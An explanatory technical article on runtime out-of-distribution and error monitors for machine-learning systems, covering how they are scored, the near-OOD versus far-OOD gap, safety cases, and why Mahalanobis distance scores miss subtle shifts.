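# Runtime monitors that catch obvious novelty but miss subtle shifts

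## What runtime monitors measure and how they are scored

A runtime monitor is a program that scores a deployed AI system while it runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many monitors measure how much an input differs from the training data. They usually flag inputs that are obviously different, but do much worse on new inputs that resemble the training data. For example, if someone uploads a picture of a truck to a classifier that sorts photographs of dogs by breed, the monitor's score will probably jump. But a picture of a wolf may get a score typical of huskies, in which case no alarm sounds and the classifier returns the name of a breed, quite possibly with high confidence.

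### The parts of a monitor

The input here is a photograph, while elsewhere it is a paragraph of text or a frame from a robot's camera. The classifier turns the input into features, a vector of numbers that represents it inside the network. Monitors usually read this vector from the layer just before the output. The last layer then converts the features into one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

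The monitor uses the features or the probabilities to compute an anomaly score, a single number meant to be higher the less an input resembles the reference data, which are normal examples used for comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest version, which uses only the probability of the winning class. The lower that probability, the more suspicious the input. A common alternative uses the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which measures distance in units of the normal spread in each direction. Both papers compute a confidence score, which is high for normal inputs, so multiplying it by −1 gives an anomaly score.

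The score only has to rank inputs correctly, so it can be useful for detection even when it is a poor measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and on average the network gave its top prediction a probability of 91%. That is far too high for an image with no digit in it, but real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

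The monitor then compares the score to a threshold and raises an alarm if the score crosses it. A person or an automated system then has to respond. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest sending unfamiliar medical cases to a human expert instead of trusting the classifier. A team can also add the flagged input to the next round of training data.

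The monitor can miss the wolf at several points in this chain. The network may map the wolf to nearly the same features as a husky. Or the features may differ, but the scoring formula gives that difference little weight. Or the score may be somewhat high but still below the threshold, because the operators set the threshold high to reduce false alarms.

### What counts as a shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the data used to build the system or the monitor, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. "Source" is deliberately loose here, and *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detectors, leaves the definition of the distribution to the application.

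*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides shifts by what happens to the correct label. A covariate shift leaves it unchanged, so a pencil drawing of a beagle should still be labeled "beagle". In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, and none of the classifier's labels is correct. The wolf and the truck are both semantic shifts.

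Test sets exist for both covariate and semantic shift. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses sets based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its covariate-shift sets include ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects at five levels of severity, and ImageNet-R, which shows the same objects as sketches, paintings and cartoons. Its semantic-shift sets include SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories outside the standard ImageNet classes. Whether a monitor should flag a blurred photo or a cartoon depends on what the monitor is for. Winkens and colleagues make the same point about lighting and camera position, which matter in some applications and are a nuisance in others.

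### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Winkens and colleagues call a test near-OOD when the normal and foreign data are meaningfully similar, and far-OOD when they are unrelated. In their medical examples, a patient with an unusual combination of diseases is near-OOD and an image from a completely broken sensor is far-OOD. They say near-OOD cases are more common in practice. They give no figures, but this seems right for most deployed systems, and it means near-OOD tests are more relevant as well as harder.

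The standard example in research uses small photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects, and CIFAR-10 has ten other classes, including cats, ships and trucks. For a classifier built on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 images are near, while SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, is far. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) put the best earlier AUROC scores, where 50% is guessing, at close to 99% for SVHN and around 85% for CIFAR-10. They also tried the near task by eye and scored about 96%, helped by having to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Better software therefore won't remove all of the difficulty, because some of it lies in the images and their labels.

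The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD data is a choice, and most benchmarks base it on human judgement about which things are alike. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) takes two classes from each of CIFAR-100's 20 five-class families as normal data and uses the other three as near-OOD. Its far-OOD sets share no concepts with the normal classes and consist of house numbers, textures, photographs of scenes, and noise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) requires every near-OOD group to include a dataset from the same source as the normal data. Under its grouping, most OOD test sets in earlier papers were far-OOD, so much of the early literature reported results for the easy case.

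The closer near sets made this way come to the normal data, the more likely they are to contain some of it. OpenOOD dropped 2,502 images from one near set because their content overlapped with CIFAR-100 classes. For the same reason, people checked every image in NINCO, a set of 5,879 images for testing ImageNet classifiers. Even with clean labels, some cases are debatable. Winkens and colleagues found that a network that had learned "truck" and "automobile" from CIFAR-10 accepted pickup trucks from CIFAR-100 as normal. This counts as a miss under the labels, though many people would call a pickup a truck.

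The alternative is to measure similarity. Winkens and colleagues do this by asking how often a classifier mixes the two datasets up even when it has seen both. They train five classifiers on the normal and foreign classes together, show them held-out foreign images, and add up the probability that lands on the normal classes. The logarithm of the average is the confusion log probability:

$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

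Here $D$ is the set of foreign test images, $C_{\text{in}}$ is the set of normal classes, and $c_k(x)$ is the average probability that the five classifiers give to class $k$. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, leopards score −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithm is natural, about 14% of the probability for a leopard goes to the CIFAR-10 classes (which include cats and dogs), compared with about 0.5% for an oak tree. Scores across all the CIFAR-100 classes range from −7.4 to −0.8. OpenOOD lists CIFAR-100 as a near set for CIFAR-10, but by this measure many of its classes are far from CIFAR-10.

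Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measure distance without training any new classifiers. They pass every image through CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one shared vector space, and compute four distances between each foreign dataset and the normal one. Two compare the datasets as whole clouds of points. The other two work class by class: how far an average foreign image lies from the nearest class average, and how far from the nearest class name written out as text. A clustering algorithm then sorts the foreign datasets into near, mid and far. The results partly disagree with the human grouping, and they move when the normal data changes:

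| Foreign dataset | Human grouping, CIFAR-10 as normal | CLIP grouping, CIFAR-10 as normal | CLIP grouping, TinyImageNet as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | near | near | near |
| SVHN (house numbers) | far | mid | far |
| Places365 (scenes) | far | far | mid |
| Textures | far | far | mid |

TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with smaller images. Taken as a whole, the house-number images lie further from CIFAR-10 than any other set, but they fall in the middle group because their distances to the individual classes are moderate.

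How the test sets are grouped affects which monitor looks best. Using CIFAR-10 and one common network, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the same three scoring methods tied for first on both the near and far sets when humans had made the split. When the sets were divided into three groups instead, one of those methods ranked first alone in the middle group, and a fourth method joined the leaders in the farthest group.

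Measured groups are reproducible, which is a real gain, but someone still has to use judgement to choose the embedding model, the distances and the number of groups. Three groups scored only slightly higher than two on the paper's measure of cluster quality (0.46 against 0.45), and on ImageNet the same rule picks two. Three versions of CLIP order the datasets similarly on three of the four distances, but not on the one that uses class names. CLIP is also weak at fine distinctions, such as telling aircraft variants apart or spotting a scratch on a machine part, which are the subtle shifts that a near group should contain. The paper notes that a dataset can be far away in CLIP's space and still fool a particular classifier, such as one that relies on background colour. It does not test whether the groups match the difficulty that classifiers actually face.

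### Detection rates, AUROC and FPR95

Suppose the monitor for the dog classifier scores ten photographs, five of dogs and five of other things:

| Anomaly score | Photograph | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labrador | ID |
| 2 | beagle | ID |
| 3 | wolf on grass | near-OOD |
| 4 | poodle | ID |
| 5 | husky | ID |
| 6 | wolf in snow | near-OOD |
| 7 | terrier in a costume | ID |
| 8 | bus | far-OOD |
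| 9 | tractor | far-OOD |
| 10 | truck | far-OOD |

If the alarm sounds at 8 and above, it catches the three vehicles and nothing else. The detection rate, the share of cases flagged among those that should be, is 3 in 5, or 60%. The false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases flagged, is zero. Lowering the threshold to 6 catches one wolf but also flags the terrier, for a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering it to 3 catches the other wolf, but three of the five dogs then set off the alarm.

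The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the chance that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID one. The table has 25 such pairs. The OOD input has the higher score in all 15 pairs with a vehicle, four of the five with the wolf in snow, and two of the five with the wolf on grass. That makes 21 out of 25, or 84%, which counts as good on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves call debatable. The AUROC is 100% for the vehicles alone but 60% for the wolves alone, on the border between poor and failing. Adding more trucks to the test would raise the overall figure without any change to the monitor, so near and far results need to be reported separately.

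AUROC also does not reflect how rare OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other, which is usual for a deployed monitor.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. Many papers count normal (ID) inputs as positive. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (2024), for example, sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Other papers count OOD inputs as positive, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the monitor wrongly flags.

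The ten photographs give different FPR95 values under the two conventions. With only five photographs of each kind, reaching 95% means getting all five right. Setting the alarm just above 7 accepts every dog but also lets both wolves through, so FPR95 is 40%. Setting it at 3 catches every OOD photograph but also flags three dogs, so FPR95 is 60%. The first figure is a miss rate and the second is a false-alarm rate. Lower is better for both, so a reader could mix them up without noticing. Lee and colleagues count ID as positive but report the share of OOD inputs caught, which is 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the positive class and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

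The two measures can also rank methods differently. On CIFAR-100, the method in *OODD* (2025) had the best near-OOD AUROC but not the best FPR95. *OODD* favors AUROC because FPR95 evaluates only one point on the curve. However, a deployed monitor also runs at one point, so good ordering elsewhere on the curve doesn't help its operators.

### A short history

Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but work on detecting them with neural networks is about ten years old. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and starting the practice of reusing existing datasets as foreign data. Their results already showed that inputs close to the training data were harder to detect than distant ones. They trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text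 and tested whether its probabilities could distinguish text from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but 61% for weblogs, which they said was lower because weblogs are closer in style to newswire. In 2018 Lee and colleagues used the network's features instead of its output probabilities, arguing that the outputs are too closely fitted to the training labels to characterise abnormal inputs well. Fort and colleagues credit Winkens and colleagues with drawing the distinction between near and far in 2020. OpenOOD included separate near and far test sets in its 2022 benchmark, and the 2023 revision supported 40 detection methods.

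## Deciding what should raise an alarm

Designers may want a monitor to raise an alarm when an input is new, when the system is about to make a mistake, or when that mistake would hurt someone. They often use one anomaly score for all three. At best, the score measures how new an input is, so it detects mistakes and harm only to the extent that they correlate with novelty.

Unfamiliar inputs and mistakes often don't coincide. A dog classifier can mistake a husky for a malamute in an ordinary photograph, and it can label a pencil drawing of a beagle correctly even though it never trained on drawings. An accuracy figure counts every mistake equally, but whether a mistake does harm depends on what the rest of the system does with the answer. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) uses road signs as an example. A car that reads a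 30 limit as a 20 limit drives too slowly, but a car that reads a stop sign as a 30 limit may go straight through a junction.

### Novel or familiar, safe or unsafe

Take a car that brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian in the way:

| | The system copes | The system fails dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks familiar** | A pedestrian crosses in plain view on a clear day, and the car brakes | A parked van half hides a pedestrian on an ordinary street, and the detector misses them |
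| **Looks novel** | A pedestrian in a carnival costume crosses, and the car brakes | Fog thicker than any in the training data hides a pedestrian |

A novelty monitor raises an alarm for the whole bottom row, which is right for the fog but needless for the costume. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) cites a similar example of an indoor robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Ceiling colour has nothing to do with the task, so the robot should work just as well under black ceilings, but neural networks often become very uncertain there.

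Subtle shifts cause harm in the top right cell, where the system fails and the monitor's score stays normal. Some inputs in this cell are in-distribution, like the half-hidden pedestrian. Others are near-OOD, like the wolf that passes for a husky. A better novelty score might catch the wolf, although Li and colleagues argue that scores built on a classifier address the wrong question. Even a better score can't catch the pedestrian, because that input isn't novel.

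### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that catching errors is the real goal and that novelty is only a stand-in for it. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one. A perfect monitor accepts everything inside the scope and rejects everything outside it, a task called out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. The scope is specific to each model, so retraining the network changes what the monitor should flag. A perfect novelty monitor depends only on the data, so it would stay the same however bad the model was.

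Errors are also easier to define than novelty. Brightening CIFAR-10 photographs in steps lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It isn't clear at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution, but each of the network's predictions is either right or wrong.

The experiments paired each of three normal datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three contained new classes, three were altered copies of the normal images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three were adversarial attacks, small changes designed to fool the network. With two network types, this made 54 scenarios.

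The researchers first simulated a perfect novelty detector to see how much it would help, which they could do because they knew where every image came from. Even on the new-class sets, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and it did worse on the altered and attacked images. Every error it missed was on an ordinary test image. It also rejected many correct answers on the altered images, which can't happen on new classes because the classifier has no correct answer to give.

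The 93% figure is probably too high for most deployed systems, because test sets contain a much larger share of novel images than those systems encounter. A network that is right 93.7% of the time makes 630 mistakes on 10,000 ordinary images. If the test set also includes 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the network gets wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 such images, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

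The team then compared six real monitors, and the rankings depended on whether the task was to catch errors or to spot OOD images. *Outside-the-Box*, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but it did not stand out at spotting OOD images. The team gave each of the other five monitors the threshold that worked best on the test data, which operators could not know in advance, so the comparison shows those five at their best.

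A monitor that uses misclassified training images as examples of normal data learns to accept errors. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out takes little effort, and it raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of *Outside-the-Box* from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

The link between novelty and error looks even weaker in a more realistic test than it does with small images and simple classifiers. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on everyday photographs of people. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. Each monitor could reject images, with its threshold set to reject about 5% of the safe ones by mistake. In the images that remained, YOLOv8 found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people with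 three novelty monitors, but 84.5% with the paper's own monitor, which was trained on images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone. The labels alone don't explain the gain, since a classifier trained on the same labels but without the detector's internal features reached only 69.1%.

### From errors to harm

A monitor that catches errors may still not prevent accidents. Guerin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 54 scenarios, propose three measures for the whole system. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost to alarms. The first two add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

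This was tested in 53 runs of a driving simulator. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, usually while the camera had a fault such as smoke, rain or sun flare. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detections jumped implausibly between frames. Any alarm stopped the car.

| Judged by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
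| Accidents, over whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor did well on individual frames, catching about three quarters of the errors and wrongly flagging 6.5% of frames. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut availability by 80%. A low false alarm rate per frame can still reduce availability this much because a run lasted 220 frames and the car stopped at the first alarm, so one early false alarm kept it stopped for the rest of the run. A car that could start again would lose less availability. The accident figure is rough because only about eight runs had an accident without the monitor.

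False alarms can themselves be dangerous. In the same paper, a drone looks for an emergency landing site, and if the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone cuts its motors and parachutes down wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on individual sites, but about a third when judged on where the drone would actually come down. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, favours this kind of evaluation, in which developers replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count both the accidents avoided and the unnecessary interventions.

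### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) assigns a separate monitor to each kind of problem. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks, often with the help of other sensors, whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data, without using the model. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's features or outputs for signs of failure. Most papers call the Mahalanobis distance on a network's features OOD detection, but this scheme classes it as OMS monitoring, because unusual features may come from an unusual image or from the model processing a normal one incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish the two.

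The team built a simple monitor of each type for a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, for example that it was within 3 nautical miles of the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees.
- The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and flagged images with extreme values.
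- The OMS monitor drew boxes around the features of correct detections, as in *Outside-the-Box*.

They tested these on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last one follows from them:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejected images with errors |
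|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the ODD and OOD monitors barely beat chance at finding errors here, while the OMS monitor clearly beat it. Dario and colleagues note that the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and conclude that the three types complement each other. That may well be true, but the gains from unrelated random rejections would add up in nearly the same way.

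The team then corrupted the images in five ways at three levels of severity. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images and the OOD monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. A medium "frosted" blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same as the 19.1% it rejected without blur. The monitor missed about 85% of the errors, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties it measures. The OMS monitor did about as badly. The paper concludes that monitors like these still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

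### What a safety case has to show

Before deployment, developers in fields such as aviation must make a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues reviewed how OOD detection fits into safety cases. They want measurable requirements for the monitor, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than a promise of "robust" detection. Developers should also plan what happens after each alarm, whether that is a fallback mode, a call to a human or retraining. The monitor has to detect both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot, and it has to finish its calculation in time even in the worst case. Very few papers report run times, and even fewer report worst-case run times.

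The review criticises papers that equate "OOD" with "unsafe" and "ID" with "safe". It also lists the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD performance as an open problem. For now, when engineers find a region that the training data covers poorly, they tend to change the requirements or narrow the ODD, and so at least acknowledge what the monitor can't do.

A detection rate measured in a test should also be discounted. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) uses a lower bound on the rate, at a stated level of confidence, from a representative sample of safety-related failures. For example, if a monitor catches all 20 failures in a test, the lower bound is 86% at 95% confidence, because a monitor with a true rate of 86% would catch all 20 about one time in twenty. A representative sample is hard to get, and if most of the 20 failures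 were obvious, the bound is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches subtle ones.

### When novelty is the only signal

Testing a monitor on errors requires labelled examples, and training it on errors requires those examples in advance. Defenders of novelty detection object that people can't label failures they haven't seen. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make this argument about robots in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Even in the simple task of putting a square on a peg, their robot dropped the square early or late, placed it at various tilts, or never picked it up. They argue that collecting a full set of failures is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible, and that a classifier trained on some failures may miss others. They therefore train only on successful runs and treat departures from these as a warning.

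*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) argues that teams can often collect failures during training anyway, so they might as well use them. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) criticises novelty detectors for memorising the training tasks, and detectors trained on labelled failures for transferring poorly to new conditions.

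The results of Zimmermann and colleagues give defenders of novelty monitors some support. On unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the share of people found was 29.1% with no monitor, 32.8% with the best novelty monitor and 34.2% with the monitor trained on failures. Training on failures therefore had an advantage of only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 19 on ordinary photographs. On sketches, the share was higher with a novelty monitor (34.1%) than with the monitor trained on failures (29.5%). None of these figures would make the detector safe to use on such images. It seems sensible to use failure labels for familiar conditions and a novelty monitor for the rest, although two monitors will usually raise more false alarms than one.

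### Writing the specification

Builders can settle much of this before they choose a score, by writing down four things. For the pedestrian camera, the specification might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The detector misses a person in the car's path. Unusual clothing doesn't count, and neither does a missed person who is safely on the pavement. |
| Shifts covered | Rain, fog, glare and blur, each at mild, medium and strong levels with separate results, plus half-hidden people in normal weather. The car does not drive itself in snow. |
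| Time allowed | 0.2 seconds in the worst case, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. |
| Cost of each error | A miss may kill someone. A false alarm causes a sudden stop, with some risk of a collision from behind. |

Monitors need a separate test of whether they raise alarms within the time limit, because AUROC doesn't measure this. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms for failed responses from the language model Apertus. A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's features) and a rule based on the maximum response length both had an AUROC of 99.9%. But on the paper's measure of early alarms, the probe scored 0.80, random alarms scored 0.28, and the rule scored zero.

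The threshold for raising an alarm should depend on how bad a miss is compared with a needless stop. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a miss is above about 0.1%. Most alarms at that threshold will be false, so the specification should also include the number of false alarms operators will tolerate.

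## Computing a distance score and why small shifts get lost in it

After specifying what the monitor should catch, the next step is to choose a formula that gives each input an anomaly score. Many monitors use the Mahalanobis distance, which adds up how unusual an input's features are in hundreds of directions. A truck sent to the dog classifier is probably unusual in many of them, so its total is high. If a wolf is unusual in only a few, ordinary variation in the rest can hide the difference.

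### The Mahalanobis procedure

The method needs a trained classifier and its labelled training data, but no retraining and no examples of foreign inputs. It has five steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features $z$.
2. Average the features of each class $k$ to get the class mean $\mu_k$.
3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class, and use the remainders to compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. This matrix records how much the features normally vary around their class mean, and which features vary together.
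4. For a new input with features $z$, compute the distance to every class mean:

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z - \mu_k)$$

5. Take the smallest of these distances as the anomaly score.

Strictly speaking, the formula gives the squared distance. Squaring doesn't change how the score ranks inputs, and most papers drop the word.

Suppose the network has only two features, which vary independently. Huskies average 10 on the first and 4 on the second, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image at (14, 4) is 4 units from the mean, or 2 standard deviations, so its distance score is 2² = 4. An image at (10, 6) is only 2 units from the mean, but that is 4 standard deviations, so its distance score is 4² = 16. The second image is more suspicious because huskies hardly vary on the second feature.

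The classes share one covariance matrix partly because there are rarely enough images to estimate a separate one for each class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix for 768 features estimated from only 500 images has no inverse.

The original version by Lee and colleagues also changed each test image very slightly in the direction that reduced its distance, then measured the distance again. It did this at several layers of the network and combined the results with logistic regression. As Müller and Hein note in *Mahalanobis++* (2025), researchers have since switched to using only the features just before the output.

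The distance also works without classes. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) uses it to monitor the internal states of a controller, with one mean for all the normal states. The method adds a small constant to every variance so that the covariance matrix has an inverse.

### Nearest-neighbour, softmax and energy scores

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training example, so it needs no assumption about the shape of each class. It can require a lot of computation on large datasets, as *ReMaD* (2026) points out, because the monitor has to compare the input with individual training examples.

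The softmax score uses only the winning class's probability, while the energy score combines all the logits into one number, $-\log \sum_k e^{\text{logit}_k}$. Unlike the softmax score, the energy score changes if every logit rises by the same amount.

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compared all four scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with each threshold set to accept 95% of normal images:

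| Score | Far-OOD images missed | Near-OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| Energy | 28.4% | 50.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 18.5% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 44.6% | 87.7% |

All four scores missed more of the near-OOD images than of the far-OOD images, and the gap was largest for the Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour score was the best of the four on far-OOD images, but the energy score did better than it on near-OOD ones.

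### The distance as a sum over directions

The Mahalanobis distance is easier to understand as a sum. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are directions in feature space along which normal variation is uncorrelated. With $D$ features there are $D$ such directions, and

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the class mean in direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the usual variance in that direction. Each term is therefore that distance, measured in standard deviations and squared. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that other sets of directions, suitably scaled, give the same total, so the eigenvectors are one convenient way to split it.

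Every direction adds to the total, including those that don't help detect the shift. If the features follow a normal distribution, each direction adds 1 on average for an unshifted input.

In a network with 768 features, such as the common vision network ViT-B, the total for normal inputs averages 768. Each term has a variance of 2, so if the directions are independent, the total has a variance of 1,536 and a standard deviation of about 39. To keep false alarms at 5%, the operators have to set the threshold at about 834.

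Suppose a new kind of input differs by 3 standard deviations in one direction and is normal in the other 767. This raises the expected total by 3² = 9, to 777, still far below the threshold. The monitor flags about 8% of these inputs, compared with 5% of normal ones, and its AUROC is about 56%. A one-sided test of the affected direction alone would flag about 91% of them at the same false-alarm rate.

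Larger shifts do better because the contribution grows with the square of the shift:

| Shift in one direction (standard deviations) | Added to the total | Flagged using the total | AUROC of the total | Flagged using that direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8% | 56% | 91% |
| 5 | 25 | 16% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 78% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

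A shift of 20 is easy to distinguish from the noise, so the same monitor can look excellent on far-OOD data and nearly useless on near-OOD data. Real features are neither independent nor exactly normal, so the figures are only a rough guide.

The comparison with a single direction is also somewhat unfair, because that test depends on knowing which direction will shift and which way. Without this knowledge, the monitor could test all 768 directions separately and raise an alarm if any looked extreme. Each direction would then need a cutoff of about 4 standard deviations to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The monitor would flag about 20% of the inputs with a shift of 3, which is better than 8% but far below 91%. So most of the loss comes from not knowing which direction to test, and combining the directions better recovers only part of it.

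The sum does have an advantage when a small shift is spread across many directions. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every direction adds about 69 to the total, enough to flag about half of the shifted inputs, even though no single direction looks unusual.

Irrelevant directions also degrade nearest-neighbour scores. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of 50,000 points scattered at random in a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of the points needs sides of about 0.996, so even the nearest neighbours are spread over almost the whole space. They therefore train the network to use only some of its features for each class.

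### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the same problem in a real network. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data, and measured how much each direction contributed to the distance. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from the class means on average. The two datasets looked alike in the remaining directions, which contributed a large part of the total distance. The distance score separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 74.9%.

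They conjectured that the leading directions hold features that distinguish the classes, while the rest hold features that all the images share. To test this, they simulated data with 1,024 directions. In the first direction, the two normal classes had means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD points were centred on −3 and +3, 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean. In the other 1,023 directions, all the points came from the same distribution.

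The first direction separates the two groups perfectly, but the full distance has an AUROC of only 83%. The arithmetic from the 768-direction example also gives 83% here, so the useless directions are enough to explain the failure.

The fix is to subtract a second distance, which ignores the class labels:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

$\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to the mean of all the training data, computed with the covariance around that mean. The anomaly score is the smallest $\mathrm{RMD}_k$. If a direction doesn't distinguish the classes, each class has nearly the same mean and variance in that direction as the training data as a whole. The two terms for that direction then nearly cancel.

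In the simulation, for a point at +3 in the first direction, that direction contributes 64 to the distance score from the nearest class and 8.5 to the score from the pooled data, a difference of 55.5. For a typical normal point, it contributes about 1 to each, so the difference is about zero. The contributions from the other 1,023 directions almost cancel when the scores are subtracted, and the AUROC rises to 100%.

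The relative distance is a likelihood ratio in another form. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of the probability density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{MD}$ plus a constant. If $p_k$ is the density fitted to class $k$ and $p_0$ is the density fitted to all the training data, then

$$\log \frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) + \text{constant}$$

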